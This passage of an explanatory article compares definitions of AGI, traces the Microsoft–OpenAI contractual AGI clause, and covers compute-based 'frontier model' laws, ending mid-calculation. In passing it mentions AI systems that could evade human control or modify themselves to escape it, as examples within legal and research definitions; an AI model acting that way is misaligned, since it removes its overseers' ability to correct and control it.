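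The vagueness of "AGI" caused more trouble for forecasters. Everitt and colleagues report a survey of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference, in which the median forecast for superhuman AGI was 2045. A later survey asked 352 machine learning researchers when machines would do all tasks better than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. The two groups may have had different opinions, but they were also forecasting different events.

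### OpenAI's economic criterion

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter sets out the company's mission and makes a promise that depends on the term. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

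Morris and colleagues see two advantages in this definition: it disregards how a system works internally, and it offers economic value as a possible yardstick. However, some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. A system might also be able to do a job yet create no economic value because laws or customers keep it out of the workplace.

The charter does not define "most" either. Suppose a system outperforms people at work that takes up 40% of all working hours but earns 60% of all wages. The system is AGI if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to hours. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which Morris and colleagues took as a sign that the company did not intend to include physical work.

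In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) calls such economic definitions anthropocentric and defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf, even in very new situations. Many animals have that ability, though they would fail the charter's test. A machine that did every office job on request but had no aims of its own would pass the charter's test but fail Minai's.

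### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. The examples are their approximate ratings from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
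|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software | Online services that pass small tasks to human workers |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
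| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

From Level 2 upwards, a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 chatbots wrote short essays and simple programs at the Competent level but were weaker at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other things, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI" overall.

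The grid rates a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. It leaves out consciousness, resemblance to the brain and physical tasks, but requires metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues compared the grid to the standard levels of driving automation, which let regulators discuss partly automated cars without agreeing on when a car becomes truly autonomous.

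They also placed other people's definitions on the grid. Two writers had claimed that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, a claim that fits the Emerging level. Legg's earlier definition fits Competent, and the charter's fits Virtuoso better. People who seem to disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore agree about what the systems can do but use "AGI" for different levels.

The names of the levels caused some confusion, because it is unclear whether an "Emerging AGI" is an AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes Morris and colleagues as rating current systems "Competent" narrow AI rather than any level of genuine AGI, although the table by Morris and colleagues places the chatbots in the general column. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves "AGI" for roughly the Competent level. A later version of *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* renames Level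 4 "Exceptional".

More seriously, the framework has no test. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass, except that it would probably be very high but below 100%. The grid also has only two columns. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this makes generality all-or-nothing, and instead propose five degrees based on how many kinds of task a system masters.

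In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, outlined a test. They divided cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Researchers would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and a large sample of people, then report what percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty. Their example profiles describe hypothetical systems because they considered existing tests inadequate, especially for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

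Their comparison group also differs from the one in the 2023 grid. It is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have the skill in question. Most such adults cannot program, so a system could beat the median person in this group at programming while doing worse than the median programmer, whom it would have to match to count as Competent in the 2023 grid.

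### Ten domains, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) did produce scores. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues drew on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built by finding which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. They left out abilities such as touch and movement, which the theory also covers, because they wanted to measure only mental abilities.

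Each of ten domains is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
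| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all in this assessment. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A typical task is to recall the name of someone the system met the day before, or a grocery list the user dictated earlier. In memory retrieval, both models got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently, but none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts.

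This method makes it hard for a developer to pick favourable tests afterwards. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates it highly for that reason, since psychologists had settled the structure before anyone argued about AGI. But Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose the tasks and weights, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Their examples are in English, and anyone may grade a system by hand, so two careful graders can reach different totals.

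Adding up the domain scores also hides gaps. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that excellence in one domain can make up for a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would instead give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

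A deeper disagreement concerns tools. Developers often make up for a model's missing memory by letting it work with a very large amount of text at once or search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a false impression of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers rarely disclose how the parts fit together and people use them together. They concede that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

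### GPT-6 Astra under the three tests

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Brockman did not apply any of the three tests, but the evidence published that month allows a rough attempt at applying them.

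Nobody had shown that Astra was AGI by the charter's criterion. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, found strong evidence of progress in using computers, learning quickly and working persistently, but not that Astra outperformed people at most economically valuable work. Its unreliability on long tasks helps explain the difference, because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. Astra could work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%, according to Huxiu. Settling the question would require comparing Astra with people across a representative sample of jobs and deciding whether physical jobs count.

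Astra was at least an Emerging AGI on the DeepMind grid, because models from 2023 already were, and it may have been a Competent one. Huxiu reports that it produced computer-checkable proofs and that, in unfamiliar environments, it invented its own notation and worked more efficiently than the median human. Both results suggest at least Competent performance on those tasks, but a Competent AGI must reach that level, measured against skilled adults, on most tasks, and nobody has agreed which tasks to count. Even an agreed list might not give a stable answer, because Astra's score on one set of questions varied by up to 37 percentage points depending on the interface.

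*A Definition of AGI* scores models in ten domains but covers none later than GPT-5. If Astra was no worse than GPT-5 in any domain, its score was at least 57%. If, like GPT-5, it stored no long-term memories, its score was at most 90%. There is some reason to suspect that it stored none, because Huxiu reports that Astra discarded the notation it had invented after each task and did not build on it later. Without long-term memory storage, Astra was not AGI by the paper's definition, regardless of its mathematical ability.

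| Test | Verdict on Astra, September 2026 | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | Not shown to be AGI | Results across a representative sample of jobs, at the reliability employers need |
| Levels of AGI | Emerging for certain, Competent possible | An agreed set of cognitive tasks, with scores from skilled adults |
| Ten domains | Not AGI if it cannot store memories; total unknown | A full set of domain scores, above all for memory after a delay |

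Even with more evidence, the tests would still give different results in some cases. If Astra remembered last week's conversation perfectly by searching saved notes, Burnell and colleagues would count this as memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues would count it as a workaround. A system that matched the median skilled adult on every cognitive task would be a Competent AGI, but it would not outperform people at most work, because half of skilled adults would still do as well or better.

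Other judgements that autumn also depended on definitions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, meaning almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. That standard is close to the Competent level, but it leaves out dealing with other people and, as he pointed out, most actual jobs. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd found that AI had clearly not met a stricter test, under which employers would have to prefer hiring an AI to hiring a person for almost any job.

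### The case against AGI as a goal

If the tests disagree this much, researchers might do better without the term. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, do not object to defining the term so much as to organizing a whole field around it. They describe six "traps" that existed before the enthusiasm for AGI but that, they argue, it makes worse:

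- People who share the word assume that they share a goal.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that no result could refute, or to claims that a model has "imagination" because it passed some test.
- Researchers present a choice about which abilities matter as if it were purely technical.
- Money, fashion or luck selects goals that have little scientific or social merit. The charter's emphasis on economic value is one of the paper's examples.
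- Developers rely on a system being "general" and put off deciding what it is for. The paper finds eight different meanings of generality in machine learning.
- A goal that supposedly concerns everybody is set by a few companies with enough computing power, without the people affected or experts from other fields.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, many goals instead of one, and a wider group of people to choose them. In practice this could mean dividing computing power more evenly among different lines of research.

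They take seriously the reply that the field needs a better definition rather than a different goal. They grant that Morris and colleagues avoid the first trap by separating the goals, predictions and risks that people attach to AGI, and that a standard with levels could name the specific risks it addresses. But they think even a careful definition would leave the field with a single goal, and that the words "general" and "intelligence" would keep encouraging hype. If researchers insist on one overall goal, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings".

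This last suggestion is weak by the paper's own standard because it is even less specific than "AGI". The claim that everyone assumes agreement on what AGI means also fits 2025 better than late 2026, when company executives and their critics were openly arguing about it. The paper gives little direct evidence that the term has changed what researchers do. Companies would probably have built larger language models for commercial reasons, whatever they called the result.

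The argument for specific goals still holds despite these objections, and some defenders of the term "AGI" have partly accepted it. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the term but distinguish AGI from six other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it. These include "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new pathogen, "Recursive AI", which could do all AI research without people, and "Replacement AI", which would make human labour obsolete. A government worried about pandemics can act on Pandemic AI without deciding whether a model is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject economic value as a sign of general intelligence, because the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent.

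### "Powerful AI" and "superintelligence"

Several company leaders have dropped the term or played it down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoided "AGI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* because he found it imprecise and associated with science fiction and hype. He preferred "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. The number of copies influences a technology's effects on the world, but neither the levels nor the ten domains include it.

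Sam Altman of OpenAI told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". By then he was writing about superintelligence as the company's next aim, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. The meaning of "superintelligence" had begun to change, as that of AGI had, because Bostrom had used the word for a machine far beyond human ability and Zuckerberg was mainly describing a very good assistant.

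Other executives kept using the term "AGI" without giving a criterion for it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days after the Astra launch. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a co-author of the ten-domain definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports the exchange but also criticizes Marcus for shifting from that definition to a bet with ten requirements, some of which sound more like superintelligence. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft once attached financial consequences to the term, but by September 2026 Brockman could announce an "AGI era" without triggering any.

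### AGI and superintelligence in legislation

In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously for long periods, "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across most domains or tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The second condition is much closer to what Legg called AGI than to what Bostrom called superintelligence, because a system can meet it by matching human performance without exceeding it.

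The bill's main provision would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an "advanced" system, which the bill defines by the amount of computing used in training. Violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. This requirement does not depend on the definition of superintelligence, but that definition affects what the department would study and the options it would prepare for Congress, which could include nationalization. The bill is not in force and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

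The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, is in force. It required the Pentagon to set up a committee by April 2026 to prepare policy on AI more advanced than any existing system, including systems that approach AGI. This duty falls on officials rather than developers. Because it began on a fixed date, nobody had to prove that AGI existed or was near. Under either text, a court could decide whether a developer had broken the law without choosing among the charter, the levels and the ten domains as tests for AGI.

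## "AGI" as a contract term: Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI gave "AGI" a commercial meaning in 2019. Under their contract, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when OpenAI had reached it. They tried a verbal definition, a profit condition and an expert panel. In April 2026 they tied most of the affected terms to calendar dates or dropped them.

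### The 2019 agreement

OpenAI began as a nonprofit but in 2019 set up a for-profit company under it to raise money. That July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in return for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's announcement referred to licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI wanted the income to pay for building AGI and would not license a technology if that went against its mission.

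The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, in which co-founder Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The drafters took this wording from OpenAI's charter, where it described an ambition, and made it singular. In the contract, the definition had to determine which systems Microsoft could sell.

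OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide whether a system was AGI. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's explanation that such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". On this account, Microsoft would have kept its rights to earlier models. Willison describes a harsher rule, under which AGI would have voided all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The difference matters to Microsoft because it has built products on the earlier models.

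OpenAI gained most from the vague wording because its own board would decide what it meant. Microsoft probably accepted this because AGI seemed remote. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote in about January 2018 that he had seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI" on a visit to OpenAI, according to emails that GeekWire found among the court filings. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected Microsoft to earn more from selling cloud computing than from the investment.

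Microsoft later gained some informal influence over OpenAI's board. After the directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed who should replace them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, objected to two candidates. He testified that they had ties to Microsoft's competitors and that OpenAI could have ignored his advice. Microsoft had therefore helped to choose the board that could declare AGI, and it had the most to lose from such a declaration. Nothing in Nadella's testimony suggests that he was thinking about this.

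### The profit condition

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test for AGI. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems had "the ability to generate" enough profit to pay its earliest investors, including Microsoft, the maximum they could receive. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, that profit would be about $100 billion.

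The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit condition as an addition to the 2019 wording, so a very lucrative system that did not outperform people at most work would not have counted as AGI. The condition also concerned the ability to generate profits, so OpenAI would not necessarily have had to earn the money first. People often shortened the definition to $100 billion in profit, which is wrong on both points.

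The figure came from limits on investors' returns. Each investment had a target return, and once investors had received theirs, the remaining profits would go to the nonprofit. A Microsoft memo from January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested, according to GeekWire's coverage of the trial. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous digest of the court filings, gives a breakdown that adds up to the same total.

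| Microsoft's investment | Target return |
|---|---|
| $1 billion (2019) | $20 billion |
| $2 billion (2021) | $12 billion |
| $10 billion (2023) | $60 billion |

OpenAI's investors had combined targets of $275 billion, according to testimony reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). A threshold of about $100 billion therefore makes sense only if it covered the earliest investors, as The Information reported. The memo supports the size of the figure but does not define AGI, so The Information's account of the investor documents is still the evidence for the test itself.

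According to Ithildin, the target for the 2023 investment would rise by 20% a year from January 2025. After four increases it would have grown from $60 billion to about $124 billion, raising Microsoft's total from $92 billion to about $156 billion. If the AGI threshold followed these targets, AGI became harder to reach each year for reasons unrelated to what any system could do.

Profit is a poor proxy for performance at "most economically valuable work", although it looks easier to measure. Competition could keep profits low even for a company whose AI outperformed people at nearly every job. The condition also concerned an ability to generate profits, so somebody would have had to forecast them, and the companies could have disputed the forecast. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The condition mainly protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could not declare AGI until it had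 a realistic prospect of paying Microsoft's full return.

Sources disagree about what Microsoft still stood to lose by then. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said that the 2023 terms had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. The Decoder also cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030. But Field (2026) writes in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* that until October 2025, Microsoft would have lost its rights once OpenAI reached AGI. Molo had an interest in showing that OpenAI had given too much away, so his description alone is not strong evidence.

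### An expert panel without published criteria

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose that can sell ordinary shares. Microsoft's first investment had given it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent. The companies signed a non-binding memorandum, which Microsoft (2025) announced on 11 September, and signed a final agreement in October.

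Under terms OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would have a licence to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

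The companies did not publish the panel's size, its members, how they would choose them or what standard it would apply. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI declined to give further details when asked. The published terms gave Microsoft no way to bring a case to the panel, because the process began with a declaration by OpenAI.

Microsoft and OpenAI had opposing financial interests in the panel's decision. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, and those payments would essentially stop once the panel verified AGI. Requiring the panel's verification mainly helped Microsoft, because OpenAI could not end the payments on its own. But making the panel independent did not make the criterion for AGI any less vague. Reuters points out that when one drug company buys another,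 part of the price often depends on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. The FDA already has standards and procedures, while Microsoft and OpenAI would have had to create a panel and give it a standard.

The restructuring also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. Without them, a profit condition based on the most that investors could receive would have had no set amount, unless the companies had converted it to a fixed sum. They did not say whether they had rewritten, kept or dropped the condition.

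Both chief executives were meanwhile playing the term down. Altman called it "hugely overloaded" during the livestream about the restructuring, and Nadella had dismissed claims to have reached AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking". Later that year Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much. A declaration under the contract, even in the same words, would have been a different speech act in Austin's terms, because only a declaration could have started the process that ended Microsoft's rights.

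On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding, including a large investment from Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", as does the process for determining whether AGI has been achieved. They did not quote the definition, so outsiders still could not tell whether it included a profit condition. The term may also appear in another contract, since Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's investment could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI.

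### Calendar dates

Two months later the companies changed the terms again. The text that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both published on 27 April does not mention AGI. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
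| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Azure, Microsoft's cloud, as the only host for OpenAI's API (the service through which other software uses its models) | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology | Until OpenAI declared AGI | Not mentioned |

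Commentators concluded that the AGI clause was gone. Willison wrote that the new wording was, "as far as I can tell", a declaration that the clause had ended. Directions on Microsoft (2026) drew that conclusion only about the payments. Field went further and reported that the companies had eliminated the clause and that there was no longer a panel.

The published terms support this for payments and exclusivity, but they do not establish that the companies abolished the panel or deleted every reference to AGI. The October terms treated research methods separately from models and products and gave them their own end date. The April text covers only models and products, so the panel could in principle still matter for research methods until the end of 2030. The companies may well have removed these provisions too, but they published a summary rather than the contract.

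Under the new dates, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether or when a panel verified AGI. Suppose OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year from 2028 to 2030 and a panel verified AGI at the start of 2028. At a 20% revenue share, the October terms would have saved OpenAI about $30 billion over those three years. If no panel ever verified AGI, OpenAI would have had to keep paying indefinitely. By agreeing to the April terms, OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early and Microsoft gave up the chance to be paid indefinitely. The Information reported that payments under the April terms were capped at $38 billion. OpenAI also gained the right to sell its products through any cloud provider.

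The dates settled when the payments would stop, but not whether OpenAI had built AGI. They also did not serve the exclusion's original purpose, which was to let OpenAI raise money from early systems without handing over the technology its mission was about. Microsoft can now use a model released in 2031 whether or not it is AGI. *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Microsoft has also begun trying to build superintelligence on its own.

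No court has interpreted the definition. In May 2026, the jury in *Musk v. Altman* found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In its own filing in that case, OpenAI (2025) had described AGI more loosely, as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". That was enough to describe a mission to a judge, but it omits "most economically valuable work", the phrase on which Microsoft's rights had depended.

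### Contracts and public law

In 2019 OpenAI's board could interpret "AGI", a vague term, in OpenAI's favour, and Microsoft later bargained for limits on that power. A law that let developers decide whether their own models were AGI would create a similar conflict of interest. If reaching AGI brought new legal duties, though, developers would have a reason to deny it rather than declare it. An independent panel could help in either case, but only if the law also specified the criteria it should use.

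Vagueness can be less of a problem in a contract than in a statute. Microsoft and OpenAI both agreed to the 2019 wording, and when it became inconvenient they could trade a change in the definition for money or other rights. They could also keep the details private. A company facing a fine under a statute has not agreed to the definition and usually cannot negotiate a new one.

Dates are also less useful in public law. They worked for the revenue share because the companies mostly needed to know how long the payments would last. They can work for a duty to prepare, such as the Pentagon's duty to set up a committee on advanced AI by April 2026. But a rule meant to protect people from a dangerous system has to apply when such a system exists, and nobody knows in advance when that will be.

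Reuters suggests catastrophe bonds as a different model. Insurers use these bonds to pay investors to take on the risk of rare disasters. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their agreement covered. Many later bonds used triggers easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a given place. A storm can still cause enormous damage without reaching the agreed speed, but insurers and investors accept that risk and can allow for it in the price. If a legislator chooses a measurable trigger that misses a dangerous AI system, much of the harm may fall on people who had no say in the choice.

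## "Frontier model": from the most capable systems to 10^26 operations

In 2023, people called an AI model "frontier" if it was among the most capable of its time or if it might be dangerous. Legislators needed something they could measure, and they chose training compute. Since January 2026, California law has defined a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. By December 2026, some of the world's most capable models were below that threshold.

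### Two definitions from July 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping to design chemical or biological weapons and evading human control.

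The definition includes models that only "could" be dangerous because new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly, and a regulator who waits for proof may act too late. But developers cannot easily tell before training a model whether it will meet the definition. Anderljung and colleagues recognized this problem. In an appendix, they suggested that a regulator could use a simple substitute and treat any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, such as 10^26 operations, as potentially dangerous. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about a fifth of that.

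Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. It defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models" and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, this means a model stops being "frontier" when a better one appears. The British government used a slightly wider definition for its Bletchley summit that also included models that match the most advanced ones.

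The two definitions come to cover different models as technology improves. Suppose a model released in 2023 could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. By 2026 many models would surpass it, so it would no longer meet the Forum's definition, but it would still meet Anderljung's because it would be as dangerous as before.

### An objection to the word

Gina Helfrich, a scholar of AI ethics at the University of Edinburgh, argued against the term "frontier AI" in *The harms of terminology* (2024). In her view, it was a new label for large generative models that were already causing harm, and it directed attention towards hypothetical catastrophes. She also objected to the term's colonial imagery. In American history, the frontier was the edge of European settlement, and settlers treated the land beyond it as free to take although people lived there. Helfrich connected this to an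 industry that takes data and cheap labour from poorer countries.

"Frontier" can also mean simply the limit of what anyone can currently do, and most AI researchers probably intend only that. But the two senses have long been connected. *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Vannevar Bush's 1945 report on American research policy, compares government support for science to providing land for pioneers.

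There is some evidence that the word spread as Helfrich described. In September 2023 the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, which soon became the AI Safety Institute. It is harder to show that the colonial image influenced any decision. Legislators kept the word but defined it without reference to that image.

### The executive order and SB 1047

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results for certain powerful models. It called these "dual-use foundation models" and described them partly by their potential to threaten security or public health. But until the Department of Commerce set technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to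 any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

The thousandfold difference shows that the drafters thought the same amount of computation could carry different risks. They also required reports on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. The drafters did not explain in the order why they chose 10^26, but it was more computation than had been used to train any model publicly known at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

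In California, Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill's title included the word "frontier", and a draft would have created a Frontier Model Division, but the bill's duties applied to a "covered model". In the first version, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, or one that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The benchmark criterion would have kept pace with better training methods, but developers would have had to predict benchmark results to know whether the law applied to them.

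The legislature passed a version without it. A covered model now had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Because both were required, a model could fall outside the law if computing became cheaper. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that costs $139 million, but below about $1.44 an hour the law would not have covered the same model.

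Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which was considering the bill's successor.

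### SB 53 and the laws that followed

That successor, SB 53, also relies on 10^26 operations. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It has four definitions, each of which depends on the one before. The same committee's September analysis sets them out:

- A **foundation model** is an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
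- A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A **frontier developer** is a person, which in law includes a company, who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, at least that much computing to do so.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

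In ISO's terms, these are intensional definitions, and the delimiting characteristic in the second is the number of operations. The act keeps neither of the 2023 meanings, so a model can be the most capable in the world, or the most dangerous, without being a frontier model under the act. A system trained only on protein sequences might fail to meet the first definition however much computing it used, whereas Biden's order had a special threshold for such systems.

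According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other modifications as well as for initial training. A developer therefore cannot stay below the 10^26 threshold by dividing one project into stages. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the finished model is a frontier model.

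The third definition protects companies that build on other people's work. If a small firm downloads a model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 10^25 of its own, the result is a frontier model. But the firm has not itself used more than 10^26 operations, so it is not a frontier developer.

All frontier developers must publish a short report when they deploy a new frontier model and must report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which the act defines by the number of casualties and the amount of damage. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for large frontier developers from $100 million to $500 million while negotiating the bill. Revenue from any source counts, so a large retailer that trained one frontier model would qualify, but a well-funded laboratory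 with no revenue would not.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Its definition of a frontier model included some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a more expensive model's output. California's definition does not mention distillation, so a small model may contain much of what a large one learned without the large model's operations counting toward its total. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The final version follows California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)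 compares all three.

### How many operations a model needs

Developers estimate training compute with the approximation

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads during training. The 6 comes from how a network learns. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

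Consider two models, each trained on 40 trillion tokens. The smaller has 200 billion parameters and the larger has 500 billion.

- Smaller model: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations
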